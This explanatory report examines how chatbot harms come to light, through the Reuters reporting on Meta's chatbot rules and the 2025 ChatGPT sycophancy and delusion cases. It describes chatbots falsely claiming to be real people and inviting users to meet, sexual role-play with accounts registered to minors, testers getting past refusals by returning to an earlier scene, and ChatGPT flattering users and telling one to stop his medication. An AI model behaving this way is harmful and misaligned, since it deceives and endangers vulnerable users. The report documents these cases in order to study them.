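# Investigative journalism and the other ways chatbot harms come to light

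## What counts as a chatbot incident and how one becomes known

A consumer chatbot is a program that any member of the public can have a conversation with. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are general-purpose chatbots, while Character.AI and Replika offer invented companions with names and personalities. People use chatbots for homework and code, and increasingly for advice about their own health. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) cites a December 2025 Rock Health survey in which 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information, twice as many as in 2024.

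Families have blamed chatbots for suicides, and some users have been hospitalized with delusions after weeks of intense conversation with them. No general system collects reports of such harm. A doctor who suspects that a medicine harmed a patient can report it to the regulator, and US airlines must report their accidents, but someone who thinks a chatbot harmed a relative has no equivalent office to contact. The EU and California require AI companies to report some incidents, but only in narrow categories. Most of what the public knows therefore comes from reporters, court filings, users who tell their own stories, and figures the companies choose to publish.

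Journalism may have become the de facto detection system for chatbot harm. Testing that claim requires defining what counts as an incident and establishing who knew about each one first.

### Outputs, harms and causes

A bad output, a harm, and a harm that the output caused are different things, though people often confuse them. A bad output is a reply the chatbot should not have given, and it may not harm anyone. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in about 4 million US conversations in 2025. They label this "harm", but it is a count of conversations with bad replies, and nobody knows how many of the users were injured. The same team searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mostly from press reports, and found six individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thinking for that year.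 The two figures differ almost entirely because they count different things.

A conversation can also end in harm without any single message crossing a safety threshold, as Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*. A reviewer who checked the replies one at a time could therefore pass them all. The researchers coded 1,331 public incidents involving children, including the death by suicide of a fourteen-year-old who had talked for months with a Character.AI persona.

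The most widely used definitions come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" actual harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. Health includes mental health, so a delusion that a chatbot helped to build would qualify. A death after the user had prompted the chatbot to bypass its safeguards would also qualify, because the definition covers misuse.

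In the same scheme, an AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, which includes near misses. If a chatbot encourages a suicidal user, but the user closes the window and phones a friend, the OECD would call that a hazard.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also count near misses as incidents. So does the AI Incident Database, which includes any "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system (quoted in Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). For chatbots, it makes sense to require actual harm, as the OECD does, but to accept allegations of it, as the database does. That makes a chatbot incident an event in which a chatbot's output or use contributed to harm, or in which someone credibly alleges that it did.

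A count of chatbot incidents should be read as a count of credible allegations, because very few incidents would remain if allegations were excluded. In *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) looked at how news articles described the link between chatbot and outcome. Of the 61 articles they could code, 33 used "alleged" and 5 used "caused". One relied on police or medical documents. Only 4 of all 71 articles acknowledged that something else might explain what happened.

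Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a failure that recurs across many people is one incident or many, and there is no agreed answer. If one version of a model flatters thousands of users into grandiose beliefs, a newspaper may cover it in one story, while a court may see dozens of lawsuits.

### Four channels

Incidents become known outside the conversation through different channels, and in each channel a different person holds the evidence and decides what to do with it.

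A reporter's material usually comes from a user or a family, and occasionally from a company insider with documents. Of the 61 articles that Chung and colleagues coded for evidence, 34 relied on chat logs or screenshots. An editor decides whether to publish, weighing the readers and possible product change a striking story can bring against the risk of a libel suit if it is wrong. These incentives probably favour documented cases in which someone is willing to be named.

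When a family sues a chatbot company, it often has the chat history, while the company has the internal warnings, the test results and the record of what its systems flagged. The family can publish the chats on the day it files, but the company's documents emerge only if a court compels their release and the case lasts long enough. A settlement can end disclosure before the most revealing documents appear. The family may win damages, but it also risks years of legal expenses and hostile public scrutiny of a dead relative's private messages.

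Users have the whole conversation and can share it whenever they like with the company, a support group or the public online. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), for example, draws on 185 reports that people submitted through a web form run by the Human Line Project, a support group. Users who come forward can get help, or recognition that the harm happened, but they risk stigma. People in the middle of a delusion don't think of the chatbot as harmful, so relatives have to report these cases, as well as those of users who have died, if they know about the conversations at all.

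Company telemetry is what a company learns by scanning, sampling or reviewing its users' conversations and accounts. Sidhu and colleagues describe the usual layers: fast classifiers that screen messages in real time, slower ones that re-examine whatever the first set flagged, and periodic sweeps through the stored logs. Unless a court or a law requires disclosure, the company alone decides what to make public. Publishing can earn it credit for candour, but can also give plaintiffs and regulators evidence to use against the company. Firms generally know more about the harms of their products than officials do, and Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, treat this imbalance as one of the central obstacles to regulating AI.

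In October 2025, OpenAI published some of what it knew in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The most relevant figure, quoted by Mengesha and colleagues, is that around 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Reporters and lawyers could not have produced this figure themselves. At the roughly 850 million weekly users ChatGPT had by that December, it comes to about 1.3 million people a week.

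Cases also come to light without journalists. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* found its cases in the health records of a US medical system.

### Three dates and two delays

Anyone comparing cases needs three dates for each: when the harm or its first warning sign occurred, when the company learned of it, and when the public did.

Detection delay is the time from the harm, or the first sign of it, until someone able to act on it finds out. This is often the company, but it can also be a parent or a doctor. Disclosure delay is the time from when the company first knows until the public or a regulator finds out.

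In a hypothetical case, a user starts describing a plan to hurt himself. The conversation begins on 1 March, a reviewer at the company reads it on 20 March after it is flagged, and a newspaper publishes the story on 20 September. Detection took 19 days and disclosure took another six months. A reader who saw only the newspaper story would think the danger had gone unnoticed for more than half a year, and would ask for better detection when most of the delay was in disclosure.

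Real incidents are harder to date. The European Commission's draft form for serious AI incidents asks for a start date, an end date and a date of detection, but Sidhu and colleagues criticize it for not formally defining any of them. The first sign of a chatbot incident may be one message among thousands, obvious only to someone who already knows what happened later. It can also be unclear when the company knew. A classifier may flag an account weeks before any employee opens it, so it is worth keeping both dates where the record gives them, because failing to read a flag is different from reading a warning and not acting on it. If the company learned of the case from the newspaper, there was essentially no disclosure delay.

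### Why a count of reports is not a rate

Suppose the number of known incidents doubles in a year. Chatbots may have become more dangerous. It may also be that more people used them, or that reporters and lawyers got better at finding cases. Mengesha and colleagues make this point about every public source of AI incidents, and it fits in one line:

reports = exposure × harm per exposure × chance of being reported

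Exposure means the number of people or conversations that could have led to the harm. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Users (exposure) | 100 million | 200 million |
| Harmed per million users | 2 | 1 |
| People harmed | 200 | 200 |
| Share of harms reported | 5% | 10% |
| Reports | 10 | 20 |

Reports double while the risk to each user halves. The number of people harmed doesn't move at all.

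Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the number of conversations in which US users sought chatbot support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm tripled between 2024 and 2025, from about 4 million to about 12 million. They estimate that conversations in which the chatbot responded badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, a factor of about 1.7, so the share that went wrong fell from 60% to a third. Over the same period, matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose sixfold, from 2 to 12, so the database may have greatly overstated the growth in bad responses.

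The estimate is rough because it applies ChatGPT's figures to every chatbot on the market, and its figure for the improvement in replies comes from OpenAI's grading of its own models. The team's simulation gives 59% of the weight to the explanation that use grew while risk per conversation fell and 10% to risk having risen, and leaves the rest undecided. This shows that the database count can't settle whether risk rose or fell. The result still isn't reassuring about the product, since more conversations went wrong in 2025 than in 2024 on any of the central figures.

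People still read incident counts as trends in harm. In TIME, Booth (2026) wrote that AI's potential to cause harm had become clearer, then cited a 50% yearly rise in reported AI incidents from 2022 to 2024. The OECD, which runs its own monitor of incidents in the news, observes that they have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share corrects for growing interest in AI stories, but it is still based on articles, and a rate of harm would have to be measured per user or per conversation.

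Some harms are also more likely to be reported than others. According to Mengesha and colleagues, news-based collections lean towards acute, dramatic events reported in English. They are therefore less likely to include a slow dependence through which someone loses their friends over two years. This is an example of selection bias, the tendency of a channel to pick up some kinds of harm, victim or company more than others. A coverage gap is a kind of harm, a place or a product that a channel hardly ever picks up, and a low count there is very weak evidence that harm is rare.

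### Who detects and who discloses

In August 2025, Psychiatric Times published *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers*, a review of the ways chatbots had hurt people. ("Iatrogenic" describes harm that comes from treatment.) Allen Frances, an emeritus professor of psychiatry at Duke, and Ramos, a student at Johns Hopkins, wrote that "there has not been systematic monitoring or research on chatbot harms", so they searched news media and technology journalism as well as academic databases for the period from November 2024 to July 2025. They called their account necessarily anecdotal.

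Most of their cases came from the news. Every reference in their passage on suicide is a news story, and at least eight of the review's references are to one outlet, Futurism. Two people with access to the medical literature had to piece together the adverse effects of a mass-market product from news stories, so plainly nobody but the press was documenting those effects in public.

It is less clear how much of that job was detection. Three of the five stories in the suicide passage cover the same lawsuit, a Florida mother's case against Character.AI, and in those the press relayed what she and her lawyers had already put before a court. The review also doesn't always distinguish real cases from stress tests, in which someone poses as a vulnerable user to see what the chatbot will do. For example, a user told Replika he meant to kill the Queen, and the review describes this exchange as a stress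 test, but the BBC story it cites is about a real man who wanted to kill her.

Frances and Ramos also accuse the companies of not carefully monitoring adverse consequences. A search of newspapers and journals couldn't have established that, because a company's monitoring doesn't appear in them. Less than three weeks later, Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that OpenAI was beginning to route some conversations to a more careful model when it detected signs of acute distress. To do this, the company must first recognise such conversations. The October figures followed.

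A rival reading is therefore that companies often detect incidents and the press discloses them. If so, reporters would still matter a great deal, but the remedy would be to press companies to disclose what they know, since better detection would do little for the public if the company already knew.

Telemetry records what people type, but not the harm that happens after they stop. A user who goes quiet may have died, recovered or switched to a competitor. A company can hold the first warning sign for months without learning the outcome until a relative, lawyer or reporter connects the two. Automated monitoring misses many ordinary technical faults too. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. A worsening delusion is presumably harder to detect than a service that has stopped responding.

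A lawsuit may also bring a harm to light before the press or the company does. Chung and colleagues collected 71 articles on 36 cases, published between September 2025 and January 2026, and classed only 12 of the articles as investigative. Of the 45 articles they could code for legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. A mention doesn't prove that the suit came before the reporting, and the sample starts when litigation was already under way. Still, the press in this sample seems to have followed the courts more than it preceded them.

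Which reading is right depends on the order of events in each case. If no one able to act on the problem had heard of it before a reporter asked, the reporter detected it. If the company was already reviewing the account, the reporter disclosed the problem, and if a complaint was already on file, the reporter publicized it.

Some published collections can't help with this because they admit an event only once it is public. AIAAIC, a well-known repository, includes "becomes public" in its definition of an incident, and Jiao and colleagues do much the same for their 1,331 incidents, so both collections omit events that a company noticed and kept to itself. For individual cases, the date the company first knew is the hardest of the three dates to obtain, since it is usually in the company's own files. When that date is missing, the case will look like one that reporters found first, and any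 tally that ignores this will give the press too much credit.

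## Reuters and Meta's rules for its chatbots

Two stories that the news agency Reuters published on 14 August 2025 are the most likely case of reporters finding something about chatbots that nobody else would have found. Jeff Horwitz, a technology reporter, wrote both stories, which are about Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. One revealed internal rules that let Meta's chatbots hold romantic conversations with children. The other was about a 76-year-old man in New Jersey who died after setting out to meet a chatbot he believed was a woman. The stories later won a Pulitzer Prize, and the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints them.

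Horwitz used a leaked document, a family's records and test accounts. Each is good evidence for something different, and readers who don't distinguish between them can easily conclude too much from the stories.

### The leaked document

Meta called its rules "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". They ran to more than 200 pages, and employees and contractors used them to decide which replies were acceptable when training the chatbots. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, along with the company's chief ethicist.

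Under these rules, a chatbot could "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". In one sample reply, the chatbot admired the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. The rules prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. A chatbot could also tell someone that healing crystals are the usual treatment for advanced colon cancer, because Meta had no policy requiring information to be accurate.

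Horwitz has protected his source. When Hendrix (2025) asked where the document came from in *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots*, Horwitz explained what Meta used it for but not how he got it. Readers therefore can't judge the motives of whoever supplied it, but they can trust the document because Meta confirmed that it was genuine despite having strong reason to deny it. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that the company had removed the passages on romantic role-play with children after receiving questions earlier that month.

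That establishes what the rules were and who had approved them, but not that any child ever received such a message. The rules set the limit of what was tolerable, and stated that acceptable replies weren't necessarily "ideal or even preferable". A policy document is therefore a poor guide to how often chatbots send such messages. A chatbot might rarely come near the limit, or it might exceed it, because models don't reliably follow their developers' rules.

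### The family's records

Thongbue Wongbandue, a retired chef known as Bue, had a stroke in 2017 and by early 2025 was getting lost in his own neighbourhood. He had been chatting on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona Meta itself had created. On 25 March he packed a suitcase to visit a friend in New York, but wouldn't say who. His wife hid his phone, his daughter tried to talk him out of it, and his son called the police, who said they couldn't keep him at home. He fell in the dark near a university car park and died on 28 March. His family found the chat the day after the fall.

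They gave Reuters the transcript, which is only about a thousand words long. The chatbot flirted with him, assured him it was real when he repeatedly asked, and gave him a street address and a door code. He had told it about his stroke and his confusion, and he never asked for romance. Having the complete transcript matters because in many chatbot cases the public sees only a few screenshots and has to wonder what the user typed to get those replies.

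The transcript also contains some evidence in Meta's favour. A notice at the top warned that an AI generated the messages and that some might be inaccurate, and the label "AI" appeared under the persona's name. But the first few messages pushed the notice off the screen, and the blue check mark that Meta uses to signal an authentic account appeared next to the profile picture.

The interviews describe his condition and how hard people tried to stop him, which a chat log can't show. They come from grieving relatives, and the police department didn't answer questions about its visit. The death certificate gives the cause as blunt force injuries of the neck. Together, this evidence is convincing about why he left the house, but it can't show how much the chatbot contributed to his death compared with his illness or a dark car park. Horwitz himself told Hendrix that the death involved "a lot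 of bad luck".

The link between this death and the leaked rules is looser than publishing them together might suggest. The notorious passages concern children. The document is relevant to Wongbandue's case because of an omission, as Horwitz found nothing in it to stop chatbots from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet.

Meta presumably had the whole conversation on its servers, but it contains no record of the fall. Meta declined to comment on the death, so it is unclear whether anyone at the company knew of it before Reuters asked. The public learned of the death four and a half months after it happened, and might never have known if the family had kept quiet.

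### The test accounts

Horwitz also posed as a user. Four months after Wongbandue's death, Big sis Billie invited Horwitz on a date at a real rooftop bar in Manhattan, and other Meta personas claimed to be real people and suggested meeting. Ax (2026) reports in *Reuters wins beat reporting Pulitzer for Meta investigations* that he set up an account registered to a fictitious 14-year-old to show what romantic role-play with minors looked like.

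He had already done this on a larger scale at his previous employer. The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025), published on 26 April, began with insiders who described their colleagues' worries. The Journal then held hundreds of test conversations over several months. In January 2025 Meta's main assistant, Meta AI, played out sexual scenarios with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, even when the tester opened by giving an age and school grade.

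A Meta spokesman called this use "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". He had a point about frequency, because the testers were looking for failures and could regularly get past the chatbot's refusals by asking to return to the previous scene. Their hundreds of chats are therefore weak evidence of how often a real 13-year-old would end up in such a chat. But they prove that the safeguards could fail, at the time of the tests, for a user whose stated age was in Meta's records. One employee had warned internally that the AI would break its rules "within a few prompts" with someone who claimed to be 13.

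A company can get closer to a rate by running a fixed set of prompts and counting the failures. Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) reported on court testimony about an internal Meta test of this kind. In results dated 6 June 2025, the chatbot failed about two thirds of the time on child sexual exploitation scenarios. Meta said it never released that product. The test gives a failure rate per hostile prompt, which is very different from a rate per user. The public learned of the results eight months later.

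Government investigators and advocacy groups also run test accounts. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial* describes how the state attorney general's office created decoy accounts of children aged 14 and younger before suing Meta over sexual material on its platforms. The Wongbandues could have told their story in a lawsuit or on their own. But getting the document depended on a reporter, or at least on someone an insider would trust with it. A regulator with the power to demand company records, such as the Federal Trade Commission, could have obtained it, but would have had to suspect that it existed.

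### Who knew what, and when

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 September 2023 | Meta unveils its first chatbot personas; Senator Edward Markey asks it to hold them back |
| January 2024 | Meta's head of child safety policy objects in writing to romantic personas under 18 |
| March 2024 | Employees write that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, has rejected parental controls |
| January 2025 | The Wall Street Journal begins its tests |
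| 28 March 2025 | Wongbandue dies |
| 26 April 2025 | The Journal publishes |
| Early August 2025 | Reuters sends questions; Meta deletes the passages on romance with children |
| 14 August 2025 | Reuters publishes |
| 26 January 2026 | The internal messages of 2024 become public in a court case |

The table has no date for the rules themselves. Hawley (2025), a Republican senator who opened an inquiry the day after the Reuters stories, asked Meta how long the rules had been in effect and demanded every draft of them. No answer appears to have been published. The Journal's sources traced the looser approach to 2023, when Zuckerberg complained that the team was being too cautious. His complaint followed a hacker conference where Meta's chatbot had proved better behaved but duller than its rivals.

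The 2024 messages come from Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), another Horwitz story, based on a filing by New Mexico's attorney general. If Meta knew of the risk from January 2024, the disclosure delay was 15 months until the Journal's tests, 19 months until the leaked rules, and two years until the messages themselves. Meta's safety staff detected the problem, and reporters disclosed it well before the court did.

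The messages also help in judging Meta's defence. Stone told Reuters that the passages "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". A bad example could easily slip into a 200-page document, and the one about the eight-year-old may have been such a mistake. Allowing romance with teenagers is harder to explain that way, because in March 2024 employees wrote that they were working on "Romance AI chatbots" that under-18s would be allowed to use. *Meta updates chatbot rules to avoid inappropriate topics with teen users* (Zeff, 2025) reported that, two weeks after the Reuters stories, another Meta spokesperson, Stephanie Otway, acknowledged that the chatbots had been able to have potentially inappropriate romantic conversations with teenagers in ways the company then considered appropriate.

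Meta says New Mexico picked its documents selectively. It says the same messages show Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots shouldn't be available to younger users and that adults shouldn't be able to create underage personas for romance. That is a fair reading of the messages, but those instructions didn't rule out non-explicit romantic chat with teenagers, which is roughly what the rules allowed.

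### Why the earlier warnings weren't enough

Markey (2023) wrote to Zuckerberg on the day Meta presented its personas and urged him to pause their release. His letter was mostly about data collection, discrimination and advertising that children might not recognize. He also asked whether Meta had studied the emotional effects on younger users, but nobody outside the company had evidence of sexual conversations yet. Meta turned down a complete pause, according to iHeart's *Markey Urging Against Meta Chatbots For Minors* (2025). Markey was also relying on the press, since the Journal had reported Meta's plans three days before his letter.

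The Journal's tests in 2025 were a much more specific warning and had some effect. Meta stopped accounts registered to minors from using its main assistant for sexual role-play and curbed explicit talk in celebrities' voices. Members of the U.S. Senate (2025) wrote to Zuckerberg three days after publication, and the South Carolina Attorney General (2025) released another letter in May. Both letters cited the Journal's article, so they largely repeated its warning.

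Meta could treat the test results as a malfunction that only needed a patch. After hearing from the Journal, it made a version of Meta AI for teenagers that refused to go "beyond kissing". Until the rules leaked, nobody outside the company could tell whether this was a gap in the fix or whether kissing was allowed. After the leak, Meta could no longer dismiss the examples as "manufactured", because its own staff had written them.

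In one of the Journal's tests, a chatbot posing as a high-school student told a reporter in Oakland that it lived there too, and suggested meeting at a real café within six blocks of him. A similar invitation led to Wongbandue's death in New Jersey, which makes the test look more serious in hindsight. The Journal published the exchange about a month after he died, but as a detail in a long article about sex and minors, and the fixes that followed did not address invitations to meet.

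### What changed afterwards

Meta deleted the worst passages after the reporter asked about them, before the story was published. Ax, also writing for Reuters, credits the "outcry over the chatbot coverage". That outcry came after the first revision, though public pressure probably explains much of what Meta did next. On 29 August Meta said it was training its systems to avoid flirting with minors or discussing self-harm and suicide with them, and was temporarily limiting their access to some characters (Reuters, 2025). In October it announced that the limits on teenagers' Instagram feeds, modelled on PG-13 films, would also cover AI chats; children's advocates quoted by Fortune (2025) were sceptical. In January 2026 it removed teenagers' access to AI companions altogether until it had built a new version.

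Congress got less out of Meta. Hawley had set a deadline of 19 September for the documents. BABL AI's *Senator Hawley Opens Probe Into Meta’s AI Policies Following Child Safety Concerns* reports that Meta handed over some material but not everything by the deadline, and that Zuckerberg declined to testify. It also mentions a joint letter from 44 state attorneys general. *Senators Press Meta Over AI Chatbots as Texas and Brazil Open Child-Safety*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, reports inquiries in Texas and Brazil.

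The firmest legal restriction came from New Mexico, in a suit the state had filed in December 2023. In August 2026 the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) required Meta to prevent users under 18 in the state from having romantic or sexualized interactions with its chatbots. It also barred adults from using the chatbots to simulate such interactions with minors. The judge observed that Meta had spent much of the trial explaining how teenagers get round its age checks, yet had expressed "exasperated surprise" that people weren't using the chatbots as intended. Reuters can't take much credit for the ruling, because the case is mainly about social media and predates both of Horwitz's chatbot investigations.

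On 4 May 2026, Horwitz and his colleague Engen Tham won the Pulitzer Prize for beat reporting. Four of the six winning stories were about fraudulent advertising on Meta's platforms. The chatbot case also entered the statistics again, because the OECD's monitor generated an incident entry, *Meta's AI Chatbots Expose Users to Harm, Reuters Wins Pulitzer for Investigation*, from coverage of the prize.

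It is much harder to find out whether the behaviour stopped than whether the rules changed. Common Sense Media (2025), a non-profit that assesses technology for families, published a risk assessment on 28 August 2025 which found that Meta's companions regularly misled teenagers by claiming to be real. The assessment came out two weeks after the Reuters stories but a day before Meta announced its new safeguards, so it doesn't show whether they worked. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Journal's or Reuters' tests since then. Meta declined to give Reuters the revised rules. New Mexico asked for an independent child safety monitor, but the judge found the proposal too vague and refused. If Meta breaks the order, the state will have to notice and go back to court.

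### Which harms this kind of reporting finds

The only person known to have died in this case was an adult, but nearly all the remedies are for children. When the stories came out, Meta told Reuters that it hadn't changed the provisions allowing false information or romantic role-play with adults. The limits on teenage accounts would not protect a man in Wongbandue's condition. Within days, Robert Mahari of Stanford worried in Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta’s AI Chatbot Policies* (2025) that policymakers would put too much emphasis on age limits when vulnerable people include anyone who is lonely. Selection bias continued even after publication, because officials chose which parts of the same day's reporting to act on.

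It also affects which companies get investigated. Horwitz had covered Meta for six years, and he continued the chatbot project when he changed employers. Meta is big enough to have safety staff who object in writing, former employees who will talk, and a rulebook to leak. The New York Times' 2025 investigation of OpenAI was also about a large American company. Some of this concentration makes sense. About three billion people use Meta's platforms, so even a rare failure can hurt many users, and a newsroom with one reporter to spare should probably assign that reporter to Meta.

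But this kind of attention doesn't show which chatbots are the most dangerous. The Journal mentioned in passing that "edgy startups" were filling app stores with companions that would produce sexual images and dialogue on demand, but it named none of the startups. A company with a dozen employees may have no written policy to leak, and if there is one, whoever leaked it would be easy to identify. A reporter is also unlikely to have spent years getting to know the staff. If a user dies, the family may have the chat log but not know whom to send it to.

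Test accounts are the only one of these methods that is easy to use on small apps, since anyone can download one and pose as a 13-year-old. Someone still has to pick the app out of hundreds and persuade an editor that readers will care about a product they've never heard of. Officials also tend to focus on well-known companies. When Hawley widened his inquiry in September 2025, his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025) listed Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap as the recipients of his demands.

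## How delusional conversations with ChatGPT came to light in 2025

Jeff Horwitz needed an insider's document to show what Meta allowed its chatbots to do, but the first signs that ChatGPT was feeding people's delusions came from users themselves. In March 2025 they were already writing to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and to newspaper reporters to share the astonishing things they believed they had learned from it.

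A delusion is a belief that someone keeps despite strong evidence against it. It can be part of psychosis, a wider loss of contact with reality, but people with no psychiatric diagnosis can have delusions too. In the best-known ChatGPT cases, a user talked to the chatbot for hours a day and came to believe that he had made a historic discovery or was living in a simulation, while the chatbot kept agreeing with him.

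### Who received the warnings in March

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reported that Altman and other OpenAI leaders received an influx of puzzling emails that month. The senders felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the emails to a few lieutenants and asked them to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the emails "got it on our radar".

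Kashmir Hill, one of the two reporters, was getting similar emails. In The Verge's podcast interview *How chatbots — and their makers — are enabling AI psychosis* (2025), she said she had received strange messages for decades, but never before from people who said a chatbot had told them to contact her. ChatGPT would assure a user that he had found something important and, when he asked what to do next, suggest telling reporters and list some names. Hill wrote back to these people, and called herself "the weird one" for doing so. Hayden Field, who interviewed her, had also been getting such emails for months.

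The same month, a woman in Utah complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that her son was having a delusional breakdown and that ChatGPT was advising him not to take his prescribed medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. Gizmodo later obtained her complaint through a records request but couldn't verify it, because the FTC had removed the personal details.

A company, a reporter and a regulator all had a warning in March, and none was clearly first. Hill learned more than the others because she interviewed the senders and found that people with different delusions were describing the same progression. She had expected them to be mentally unstable, but many seemed fine. Some had spent one sleepless night with ChatGPT and were no longer sure what to think of it.

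The messages Hill received were a biased sample. The Decoder's *NYT reporter says ChatGPT is steering users* quotes the chatbot's description of her as "empathetic" and "grounded", so ChatGPT itself influenced which journalist heard about its failures. Someone who thinks he has a plan to save the world also has much more reason to contact a newspaper than someone who has fallen in love with a chatbot, and people in the worst condition may be unable to write at all.

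OpenAI also had warnings from 2020, when the companion app Replika was using its language model. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, found that the model sometimes answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the Times that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

In autumn 2024, researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. That doesn't prove heavy use harmed them, since unhappy people may talk to a chatbot more, but it gave the safety researchers the idea of nudging people to take a break during very long sessions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the findings about heavy users went online in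 March, while the odd emails were arriving. Some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the break reminder made no progress for months.

### The update of 25 April

The public first heard that something was wrong with ChatGPT because its praise had become ridiculous. GPT-4o, the default model for most users, had started to praise everything. When someone mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea had potential.

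The technical term is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them whether or not they are right. It can arise from how companies train chatbots. OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and user approval, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For the April update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. It believed that the new signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

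OpenAI's tests before the release mostly came out well. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares the results, users liked the update. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were also more likely to come back every day. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. In the remaining check, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check", experienced staff talked to the model and judged how it felt. They had doubts, but OpenAI released the update anyway, starting on Thursday 24 April and finishing the next day.

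OpenAI described those doubts as much vaguer than three employees remembered them. The company wrote that testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some had found the model's behaviour "slightly off". The employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review.

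Within two days, users found the problem that the tests had missed. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough complaints and internal data to act. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday 28 April it began a full withdrawal that took about 24 hours. No other problem in this story came to light nearly as fast. It helped that the symptom appeared in ordinary conversations and that people enjoyed posting screenshots of it, whereas a man who thinks he is a prophet doesn't see his chat as something to complain about.

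The withdrawal also undid less than it seemed to. OpenAI wrote that users now had an earlier GPT-4o with "more balanced responses". This was the version from late March, one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman himself had complained were too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it to preserve its gains in maths, science and coding. The default model didn't change again until GPT-5 arrived in August.

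The April update is therefore a poor explanation for the delusions. The emails to Altman and Hill began weeks before it. In May, after the update was withdrawn, Eugene Torres, the Manhattan accountant whose story the Times told in June, started discussing whether he lived in a simulation. The Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation that ran in The Observer, describes a "two-week period" of peak sycophancy, although by OpenAI's dates the update lasted about five days. The psychiatrist Tom Pollak of King's College London considers this period the clearest evidence yet that companies can shape what their users believe. The episode shows that a company can make a chatbot much more flattering without intending to, but nobody measured how the update affected users' beliefs.

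### Rolling Stone and The New York Times

Rolling Stone published its story on 4 May, six days after the withdrawal began. The story began with a Reddit thread called "Chatgpt induced psychosis". In the thread, as quoted by Mind Matters, a 27-year-old teacher wrote that her partner believed ChatGPT gave him "the answers to the universe". She read his chat logs and found the chatbot talking to him as if he were the next messiah. Others replied with similar stories about people they loved.

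Partners and relatives had noticed these cases, and the magazine brought them to a wider audience. Some had begun well before the story ran. In KQED's *AI Prophets and Spiritual Delusions*, Miles Klee, who wrote the story, described a woman whose husband began using the chatbot around 2023 and within weeks became someone she hardly recognized. Up to two years may have passed before anyone outside the family heard of it. She had nobody to report it to, and until she saw others describing the same thing, she had little reason to think it was more than her own husband's breakdown.

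On 20 May, the OECD's incident monitor added an entry, *ChatGPT-Induced Religious Psychosis Sparks Mental Health Concerns* (2025), which summarized the Reddit posts and the Rolling Stone story but included no new cases.

Hill's story appeared on 13 June, 40 days after Rolling Stone's. According to The Star's reprint, *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025), Torres had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice until he asked it about simulation theory. It told him that the world had been built to contain him. After he told it which drugs he took, it instructed him to stop taking his sleeping pills and an anti-anxiety medicine, take more ketamine and see other people as little as possible, and he did.

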